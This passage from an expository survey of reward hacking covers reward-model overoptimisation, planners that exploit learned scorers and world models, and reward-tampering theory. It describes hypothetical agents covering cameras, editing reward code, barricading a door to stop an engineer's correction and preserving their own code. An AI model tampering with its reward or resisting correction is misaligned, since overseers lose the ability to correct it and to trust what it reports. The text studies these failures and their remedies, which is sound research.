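Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because they think nobody can predict which policies training will reach. They cite the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so effectively that it broke the simulator. They acknowledge that their conservative definition weakens their conclusion that designers should treat learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimise.

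Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive and propose another. Theirs starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy had. Reversals that the agent never encounters don't count under this definition, and a proxy can be wildly wrong where the base policy never goes. Rewards that were never reasonable, such as the exact opposite of the true one, don't qualify as proxies.

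Under this narrower definition, hacking still occurred in all four realistic settings that Laidlaw and colleagues tested: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a language model trained on human preferences. In each, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when reinforcement learning optimised the proxy. In the traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes as long as the automated cars drove like people.

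So a reversed ranking can be harmless if the agent keeps to familiar behaviour, but optimisation tends to move the agent away from that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising the agent enough for visiting different states and actions from the base policy puts a lower limit on the change in true return. The stronger the correlation under the base policy, the smaller the penalty has to be.

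## What happens when an agent searches hard against a learned reward

Search can lead an agent away from familiar behaviour and towards errors in its learned reward. A candidate may score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Comparing more candidates raises the chance of finding both a good one and one that the reward model greatly overrates.

### The optimiser's curse

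Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so it overestimates the option's value by an average of 0.85. With 10 such options the average overestimate is 1.54, and with 1,000 it is 3.24. The overestimate shrinks when the true values lie further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's simulated figures.

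One remedy is to move each estimate towards the average before relying on it. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. In the simplest case, the true values $X$ and the errors $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average 0. A candidate with score $\hat x$ then has an expected true value of

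$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true values and errors vary equally, a candidate that scores 3 above the average has an expected true value 1.5 above it. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so in this case the curse makes an agent too optimistic but doesn't make it choose badly.

Search does harm when the scorer makes much larger errors on some candidates than on others. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about ordinary candidates, whose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but one candidate in 1,000 is a strange one that scores 10 and is worth −5. With 10 candidates, a strange one is present only 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring candidate is worth 1.5 on average. With 100 candidates, that average rises to 1.8. With 1,000, a strange candidate is present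 63% of the time and the average falls to −2.0.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these. They then optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-$N$ or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

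They measured how far each method had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

This is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the original rarely gave. For best-of-$N$ they calculated it as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

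$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$N$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict results up to 60,000.

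Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

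In the same study, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-$N$ did for a similar improvement. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The experiments measured quality with GPT-4's judgments. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the decline in quality.

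Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most $K$ and learns from $M$ comparisons, its average gain is at most

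$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. When labels are the limiting factor, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. The amount of search should grow just as slowly. Ten times as many labels justify increasing $K$ by about 2.3.

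Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. But the labels again came from a reward model rather than people.

### Search by a robot planner

A robot that plans with a learned reward searches again at every step, often using a reward model trained on only a few hundred labels. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how this affects the true return. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

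The planner uses Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI) and begins with a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, MPPI takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 actions and makes 256 noisy copies of it. A learned scorer gives each copy a total score $\hat J_i$. MPPI then averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to $\exp(\hat J_i/\lambda)$. It carries out the first action of the average and plans again.

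The temperature $\lambda$ controls how hard the planner searches. Suppose four plans score 0, 1, 2 and 5. At a temperature of 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, the plan scored 5 gets 55% of the weight and the plan scored 0 gets 10%. At 0.01, which they call hard search, the top plan gets essentially all the weight, as in best-of-$N$.

They tested two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For the walkers, crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips, and their choices agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For the arm, a program generated up to 2,000 labels, 86% to 88% of them correct and the rest deliberately wrong. The two researchers also compared some of the drawer and plate clips themselves, without knowing their true returns, and could answer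 "can't tell".

The planner used the real simulator to predict the effects of its actions, so errors in a world model could not explain its failures. Running it with the true reward as a "perfect scorer" showed how much return the planner lost by using the learned scorer. The table gives the average true return and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Controller | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
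|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

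On the drawer task, hard search with a perfect scorer raised the return from the cloned policy's 898 to 1,090. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels, hard search lowered the return to 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With one trained on 300 human labels, the return fell to 216, 76% below the cloned policy's, and the drawer never opened. In one recorded episode with the synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data did not cover. In another, with human labels, it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

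In Hopper, hard search made the robot fall over before the end of most episodes, even with the perfect scorer, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead. Gentle search with the perfect scorer did better than the cloned policy, at 575.

Hard search sometimes works well. On the window task, it raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. On the drawer task, more labels made hard search safe, and the return was 948 with 2,000 synthetic labels. But on the plate task, with the same number of labels, the return was only 319 under hard search, compared with 977 under gentle search.

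Bakshi and Bose checked that the problem did not depend on the simulator or the type of scorer. When they replaced the simulator with a learned dynamics model, hard search still lowered the drawer return from 842 to 650. With a scorer that learned from camera images, the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs.

They also tested best-of-$N$ on single actions, using noisy copies of the cloned policy's action as candidates. Taking one copy at random gave a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Choosing the best of 16 with a scorer trained on 500 synthetic pairs gave only 530 and 375. On the plate task, even choosing the best of four was worse than taking one at random. With a scorer trained on 2,000 pairs, choosing the best copy beat taking one at random for every $N$ they tried.

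The experiments are small. Most results are averages over 10 runs, and the main ones are averages over 20. The drawer result of 504 has a standard error of 74. All the tasks are simulated, the scorers are small networks, and the human labels for the arm come from two people. The fall from 898 to 216 is too large to be noise, but we can't infer from it how often a full-sized robot would fail in this way.

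### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons they kept out of its training. The scorer trained on 300 human drawer labels had the highest accuracy on this test, 97%, but hard search with it failed every time. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had an accuracy of 88%, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns on the planner's own 256 candidates.

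The two checks involve different comparisons. The recorded clips included both clean and very noisy attempts, which are often easy to tell apart, while the planner has to choose among slight variations on a single plan. A scorer can therefore be good at one task and nearly useless at the other. The Hopper scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the true per-step reward in the recorded data, but 0.66 with the returns of the planner's candidates.

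The human labels lacked information about close cases. The labeller could not tell the clips apart in 55 of the 300 pairs, and high accuracy on the rest does not make up for this. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 labels with the true ranking, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Still using the true ranking, they got the same result after dropping 55 random pairs, but no successes after dropping the 55 pairs that the labeller could not decide.

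Hard search also changes which states the robot visits. In most settings where hard search did harm, the scorer ranked candidates less accurately in these new states than in those the cloned policy visits. With synthetic labels on the drawer task, the scorer's estimate of the episode rose as the true return fell, which suggests that the robot had found states the scorer overrates. With human labels, both fell. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimiser's curse repeated at every step, with the robot repeatedly choosing plans that look good only until it plans again. They present both explanations as unproven interpretations of the results.

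### How much gain a planner can guarantee

A planner could calculate how much to rely on its scores if it had a measure of how much the scoring errors varied among the candidate plans. Each of the $N$ plans has a weight $w_i$, and the weights average 1. Equal weights mean no search. Plan $i$ has true return $J_i$, score $\hat J_i$, and scoring error $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$.

The predicted gain $\hat\Delta$ is the weighted average of the scores minus their plain average. The true gain $\Delta$ is the same quantity for the true returns. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors:

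$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)\,e_i = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e)$$

The second step subtracts the average error $\bar e$ from each error. This changes nothing, because the terms $w_i-1$ add up to zero. An error shared by all the plans therefore has no effect on the choice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of products is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

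$$\Delta \ \ge\ \hat\Delta - \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the plans, and $s$ is the distance the planner has moved from equal weights. The true gain is at least the predicted gain minus $\sigma_e s$. Bakshi and Bose disclose that they used the AI system Claude for their derivations, experiment code, literature search and writing, and that they reviewed all of it. This derivation is short enough to check by hand.

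The four plans scored 0, 1, 2 and 5 have an average score of 2. The table compares three ways of weighting them.

| Weights | Predicted gain | Distance moved | Guaranteed gain, error spread 1 | Guaranteed gain, error spread 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3 | 1.73 | 1.27 | −0.12 |

With an error spread of 1, taking the top-scored plan guarantees a gain of 1.27 over the average, the most any weighting can guarantee. With a spread of 1.8, it no longer guarantees a gain. In the worst case for that plan, the true returns are 1.04, 2.04, 3.04 and 1.88, so it does slightly worse than the average of 2. The weights 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 still gain 0.19 in that case, and they guarantee a gain of about 0.07 against any errors with a spread of 1.8.

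Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee always comes from weights of the form

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right)$$

with $c$ chosen so that the weights average 1, and $\lambda$ so that $\lambda s$ equals the error spread. They call these $\chi^2$ weights, after the divergence $s^2$. The weights 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 have this form, with $c=0$ and $\lambda=2$, and are very close to the best choice for a spread of 1.8. Once the error spread reaches 1.87, which is the standard deviation of the four scores, no weighting can guarantee a gain and the planner should not search.

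Larger searches make the top plan harder to trust. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 256 candidates scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, but its distance is $\sqrt{255}\approx 16$. Choosing it therefore guarantees a gain only if the error spread is below about 18% of the score spread.

This is a worst case, and errors usually align less closely with the weights. In ten of the thirteen settings that Bakshi and Bose examined, hard search gained more on average at a single decision than the cautious rule did. But hard search lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of return at its worst states, and a robot that plans at every step has many chances to reach such a state. The cautious rule, when given the true error spread, did not lose at any of 2,042 states.

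The guarantee also compares the planner only with the average noisy plan, which is a modest baseline. On most of the tasks, adding noise to the cloned policy's plan lowers return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, so a planner can gain by selecting among noisy plans and still do worse than the cloned policy. On the window task, the noise lowers return by only 0.33 standard deviations, which helps explain why search works there. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens beyond the planning horizon.

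### Remedies compared

On a real robot, the spread of the scorer's errors is unknown. One way to estimate it is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree, but scorers trained on the same labels share many of their mistakes. In these experiments, disagreement underestimated the true spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

The calibrated method that Bakshi and Bose propose instead asks someone to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the scorer orders a share $c$ of the pairs in the same way, the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is

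$$\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big)$$

and the estimated error spread is $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores. For the four plans, a scorer that orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly would have an estimated error spread of 1.78, close to the 1.8 in the example above. At 50 pairs or fewer, the planner gives every candidate equal weight.

The table compares this method with three others. The first, a cautious ensemble, rates each plan by the average of five scorers' scores minus one standard deviation. The second applies $\chi^2$ weights to the plain average of the five scores. The third, automatic temperature, adjusts the strength of the search as the robot acts.

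| Remedy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| $\chi^2$ weights on the ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

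Ensembles helped most on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the robot reached states the scorers disagreed about. They helped little on the plate task or with human labels. Gentler search protected more reliably, with returns of 707, 851 and 950 on the three arm settings, but with human labels it did no better than no search.

The calibrated method was the only remedy in the table that succeeded in every arm that was run, partly because it avoided searching. With human labels it never searched, and on the drawer and plate tasks its average return was 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's. Running the cloned policy without the planner would have been better on those tasks. On the window task, where search helps, the method's caution lost some of the gain.

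Most of the calibration rankings came from the true returns, which a deployed robot would not have. When one researcher ranked the pairs for a scorer trained on his own labels, the method relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. A person who makes the same mistakes as the scorer can't detect them. Ties also contributed to the problem, since both researchers called about 70% of the pairs too close to judge. After a correction for ties, the first researcher's rankings also led to success in all 10 runs.

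Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 drawer pairs, let the planner act on it, and used the other 250 labels for clips of the resulting behaviour. Hard search then achieved a return of 834 instead of 504, with 8 successes in 10 runs. Adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975 and 10 successes, which is better than the cloned policy and about as good as using 2,000 labels from the original recordings. The new labels correct the scorer's errors that the search finds, while the other remedies only limit how far the planner acts on those errors.

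### Plans that exploit a world model

Search can also exploit errors in a world model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare the resulting plans to adversarial examples, such as a meaningless pattern of colours that an image classifier labels as a cat with near certainty. They call a plan adversarial if the world model wrongly predicts that it will reach the goal.

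They tested published world models, including DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which plan towards an image of the goal. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which refines a plan in rounds, much as TD-MPC2 does. It kept the best 30 of 300 action sequences in each round. With DINO-WM, the plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

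To see how common this exploitation was, Tian and colleagues ran each round's plan in the simulator and counted the problems that a planner solved at some point but no longer solved by the end. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved. In the other six, it lost at most 8%.

The world model's predicted distance to the goal was almost the same for plans that worked and plans that failed, and other measures computed from its predictions were little better at telling them apart. The researchers therefore trained a small network to infer the actions connecting two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions differed from the inferred ones. On the wall task, this "round-trip check" raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. Stopping at the best round gave 56%, and penalising disagreement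 among five world models gave 61%.

The failures on that task came mainly from a fault in the training data. The agent moved twice as far per action in the recorded images as in the stored positions. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82% without the check. Frequent replanning also hid much of the problem. With two plans per episode, each stopped after 10 rounds, the ordinary planner succeeded 88% of the time. In the six combinations that rarely lost solved problems, the check did not help significantly, and in one it coincided with a drop in success from 67% to 52%.

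*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) examined whether gradient-based planners exploit a world model more than sampling planners do, since they can adjust a plan directly towards an error. The gradient-based planner it tested starts with a sampled plan and improves it by solving a series of simpler problems around it. At the shortest horizon, every planner's predicted return exceeded the actual return by about 2, partly because the value function was trained to be optimistic. The gradient-based planner was no more optimistic than the sampling planners, within the margin of error. Without the sampled start, the same method was the most optimistic planner at longer horizons. The comparison covers only two navigation tasks, with 30 episodes per setting.

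People can also help repair a faulty world model by judging which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. Asking them which is better could reinforce the model's errors, because they might prefer a sequence in which a robot reaches its goal quickly by passing through a wall. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains world models on judgements of realism, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the probability that the model gives to each sequence in place of a reward.

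To save labels, RENEW collects them for situations in which several copies of the model make different predictions. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random. Learning a model from scratch this way took far more labels, about a million to match a model learned from 1,000 observed moves. A program supplied all the labels by comparing the sequences with the true outcome, so the method still needs testing with people. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured success by the accuracy of the model's predictions, not by the return of an agent that plans with them.

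## Whether the agent maximises the reward signal or the outcome it stands for

More labels and better world models reduce the errors that search exploits. But an agent whose predictions are all correct can still do something its designers didn't want if it can tamper with the equipment that measures its success.

Suppose a robot sorts rubbish, and its reward is the number of sorted items a program counts in a camera image of the bin. A day of sorting earns a reward of 8. The robot could instead tape a picture of a full bin over the lens, which would earn 10 without sorting anything.

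A robot that forecasts the reward signal covers the camera with the picture because it predicts a reward of 10 for doing so and 8 otherwise. The forecast is correct, so a more accurate world model would not change the choice. MuZero and Dreamer learn to predict the rewards they receive, so either would come to prefer covering the camera once its model had learned how that affects the reward.

A different robot predicts the state of the world after each plan, including the contents of the bin, and scores that state with its current reward function. Sorting puts eight items in the bin, which scores 8. Covering the camera leaves the bin empty, which scores 0, so this robot sorts.

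The method fails if the robot applies its reward function to predicted images instead of predicted states. With the picture over the lens, the predicted image shows a full bin and the counting program scores it 10, so the robot covers the camera. Using the present reward function still has some benefit. If the robot could also edit the counting program to always return 100 and then leave the bin empty, it would have no reason to do so, because it would score that plan with the unedited program.

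| What the robot computes for each plan | Sort | Cover the camera | Edit the program | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the reward signal | 8 | 10 | 100 | Edit |
| Present program applied to predicted images | 8 | 10 | 0 | Cover |
| Present reward function applied to predicted states | 8 | 0 | 0 | Sort |

The robot in the second row has no reason to edit the program, because it scores the predicted images with the unedited version.

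### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can change the reward function, as the robot does by editing the program, or change the information the function receives, as the robot does by covering the camera. The boat in CoastRunners earned its points under the game's own rules, so cases like it don't count as reward tampering.

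Whether an action counts as tampering depends on how the designers interpret the environment. In a plain Markov decision process, editing a program is just another action that leads to a high-reward state. To call this tampering, the designers have to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what the agent should leave alone.

Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. In 1954 experiments, rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains did so until they forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most reinforcement-learning agents were not yet capable of serious tampering with their rewards.

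### The delusion box

Early theory started from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. A real robot's camera and computer, by contrast, are part of the world it acts on.

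Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), moved a step closer to that situation by giving AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$. The environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box passes observations through unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

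For a reinforcement-learning agent, the observation includes the reward, so the agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects to earn honestly if it has one. Using the box is then worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent could always earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

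$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If we divide the sorting robot's rewards by ten, honest work earns 0.8, and the robot covers the camera once it is more than 83% sure that this will succeed.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. The first has a goal defined by its observations, and the value of reaching that goal halves with each step. If two fake observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, the box is worth using once its probability exceeds $2^{2-10}$, or 0.4%. The second is rewarded for predicting its inputs, so it programs the box to produce something perfectly predictable. The third seeks knowledge and has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the complicated world outside from faked observations.

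Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. However, such an agent resists tampering with its observations because it has no goal other than knowledge. A knowledge-seeking robot would leave the camera uncovered, but it would have no reason to sort rubbish.

Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. An agent that uses the box collects the maximum reward for as long as it keeps running, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. In a simplified case, the agent can fake its reward while still receiving true information about its surroundings, and the only other program it could become earns nothing. They argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent in this case behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code.

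### Scoring histories or beliefs

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey described agents that apply a utility function to the history of their observations and actions. He called this observation-utility maximisation, according to Everitt and colleagues. A robot of this kind has no reason to edit the counting program. The right utility function could also discourage it from tricking the camera with a picture, because the history records that the robot taped the picture up, and the function can assign zero reward from then on.

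Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can reward only histories that follow that policy. This is not much help in practice, since anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing reward on the agent's belief about the state of the world. A robot that has covered its camera still estimates that the bin is empty, because it remembers what it did. The robot uses observations to keep this estimate accurate, but its reward is calculated from the estimate rather than directly from the observations.

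This works only if the estimate contains the relevant fact and the reward function reads it correctly. Training a model to predict images encourages it to track the state of the real bin only if some later image might reveal that state, for example after the robot removes the picture. Retraining might also change how the model represents 90% confidence that the bin is full, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that reads the first number would then reward an empty bin.

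If a robot uses the same camera to see and to earn reward, covering the camera also deprives it of information it needs, which discourages it from doing so. If the reward comes from a separate camera, the robot can cover that one and still see.

### Anticipating or ignoring a new reward function

Everitt and colleagues use the name current-reward-function optimisation for the practice of scoring imagined futures with the function the agent has now. Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Let $\Theta_t$ be the version of the reward function in force at step $t$, and let $k$ be the present step. A standard agent and a current-reward-function agent maximise different sums:

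$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

An edit made now changes only the later versions, which do not appear in the second sum but can still affect it indirectly, because the agent will act on them later.

Suppose the sorting robot should collect metal, but its reward function mistakenly gives it 1 for each glass bottle and nothing for metal. An engineer will correct the mistake at noon. The robot can sort four items before noon and four after, and barricading the door would take as long as sorting one item.

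One version of the robot anticipates how it will behave after the correction. If it lets the engineer in, it predicts four bottles in the morning and four pieces of metal in the afternoon, which its present function scores as 4. If it barricades the door, it predicts seven bottles, so it barricades the door. Another version ignores the correction's effect on its later behaviour and plans as though it will keep sorting glass all day. It predicts eight bottles if it leaves the door alone and seven if it barricades the door, so it lets the engineer in.

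Everitt and colleagues call these agents TI-considering and TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency, a change in what the agent prefers from one step to the next. Their algorithm for the ignoring agent predicts the states that would follow from each possible policy, scores them with the present reward function and takes the first action of the best policy. The considering agent needs more computation. It works backwards from the last step to find what it would do in every state under every reward function it might have by then. It then chooses the action whose consequences score best under its present reward function.

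A grid example illustrates the difference. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on special tiles. The optimal standard agent changes the function to reward both and collects everything. The considering agent avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. The ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds.

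Both results depend on assumptions about the reward function. It must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward function must also score states of the world, not future versions of itself. For the considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper just to learn from the user's reaction.

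The better choice depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to correct it. A considering agent protects the function from both damage and correction. An ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't prepare for them, so it might push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may consider them.

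An agent can also prepare for corrections without resisting them if it treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid example, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible. However, the designer has to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake there could make the agent dismiss a genuine correction. The agent might also seek information in unacceptable ways, such as interrogating the user.

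### Why past rewards cannot settle the question

If the sorting robot has to learn its reward function from the rewards it has received, it may be unable to tell whether reward comes from sorted rubbish or from what the camera sees. Both hypotheses predict every past reward correctly if nothing has ever covered the camera.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that ambiguity about whether reward comes from the outcome or the signal that stands for it would lead an advanced agent to take control of its own reward. To explain the argument in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. Even with this perfect measure,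 the agent can't tell from its past whether it earns reward for the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis the designers wanted the agent to hold, that reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, an agent that maximises reward tries to control what the camera sees.

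The sorting robot's figures show when such a test is worthwhile. Suppose the robot has $T$ days left and gives probability $p$ to the camera hypothesis. It can cover the camera for one day and then do whatever turns out to pay more. On the first day this costs $8-10p$ on average compared with sorting. With probability $p$, it then gains 2 on each of the remaining $T-1$ days. The test pays if

$$p > \frac{4}{4+T}$$

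With one day left, the robot has to be 80% sure of the camera hypothesis before it tries the picture. With five days left, the threshold is 44%, and with 1,000 days it is 0.4%. These thresholds don't account for the chance that someone stops the robot.

Cohen divides the full argument into six assumptions, and the interview raises exceptions or objections to each.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.* A policy trained for one narrow task might do well without any. Cohen replies that many valuable tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward as it goes along, like someone playing an unfamiliar video game.

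2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty and tests hypotheses when the information is worth the cost.* Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce such agents, but he has designed one that does not plan this way, so the assumption is not inevitable.

3. *It does not start out almost certain that reward comes from the intended outcome.* A chess program probably would, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game. One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answers that the agent could then conclude that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has marked it as invalid. Each such exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough of them could make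 an agent disregard it.

4. *Experiments are cheap.* They are expensive for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, as the calculation above shows.

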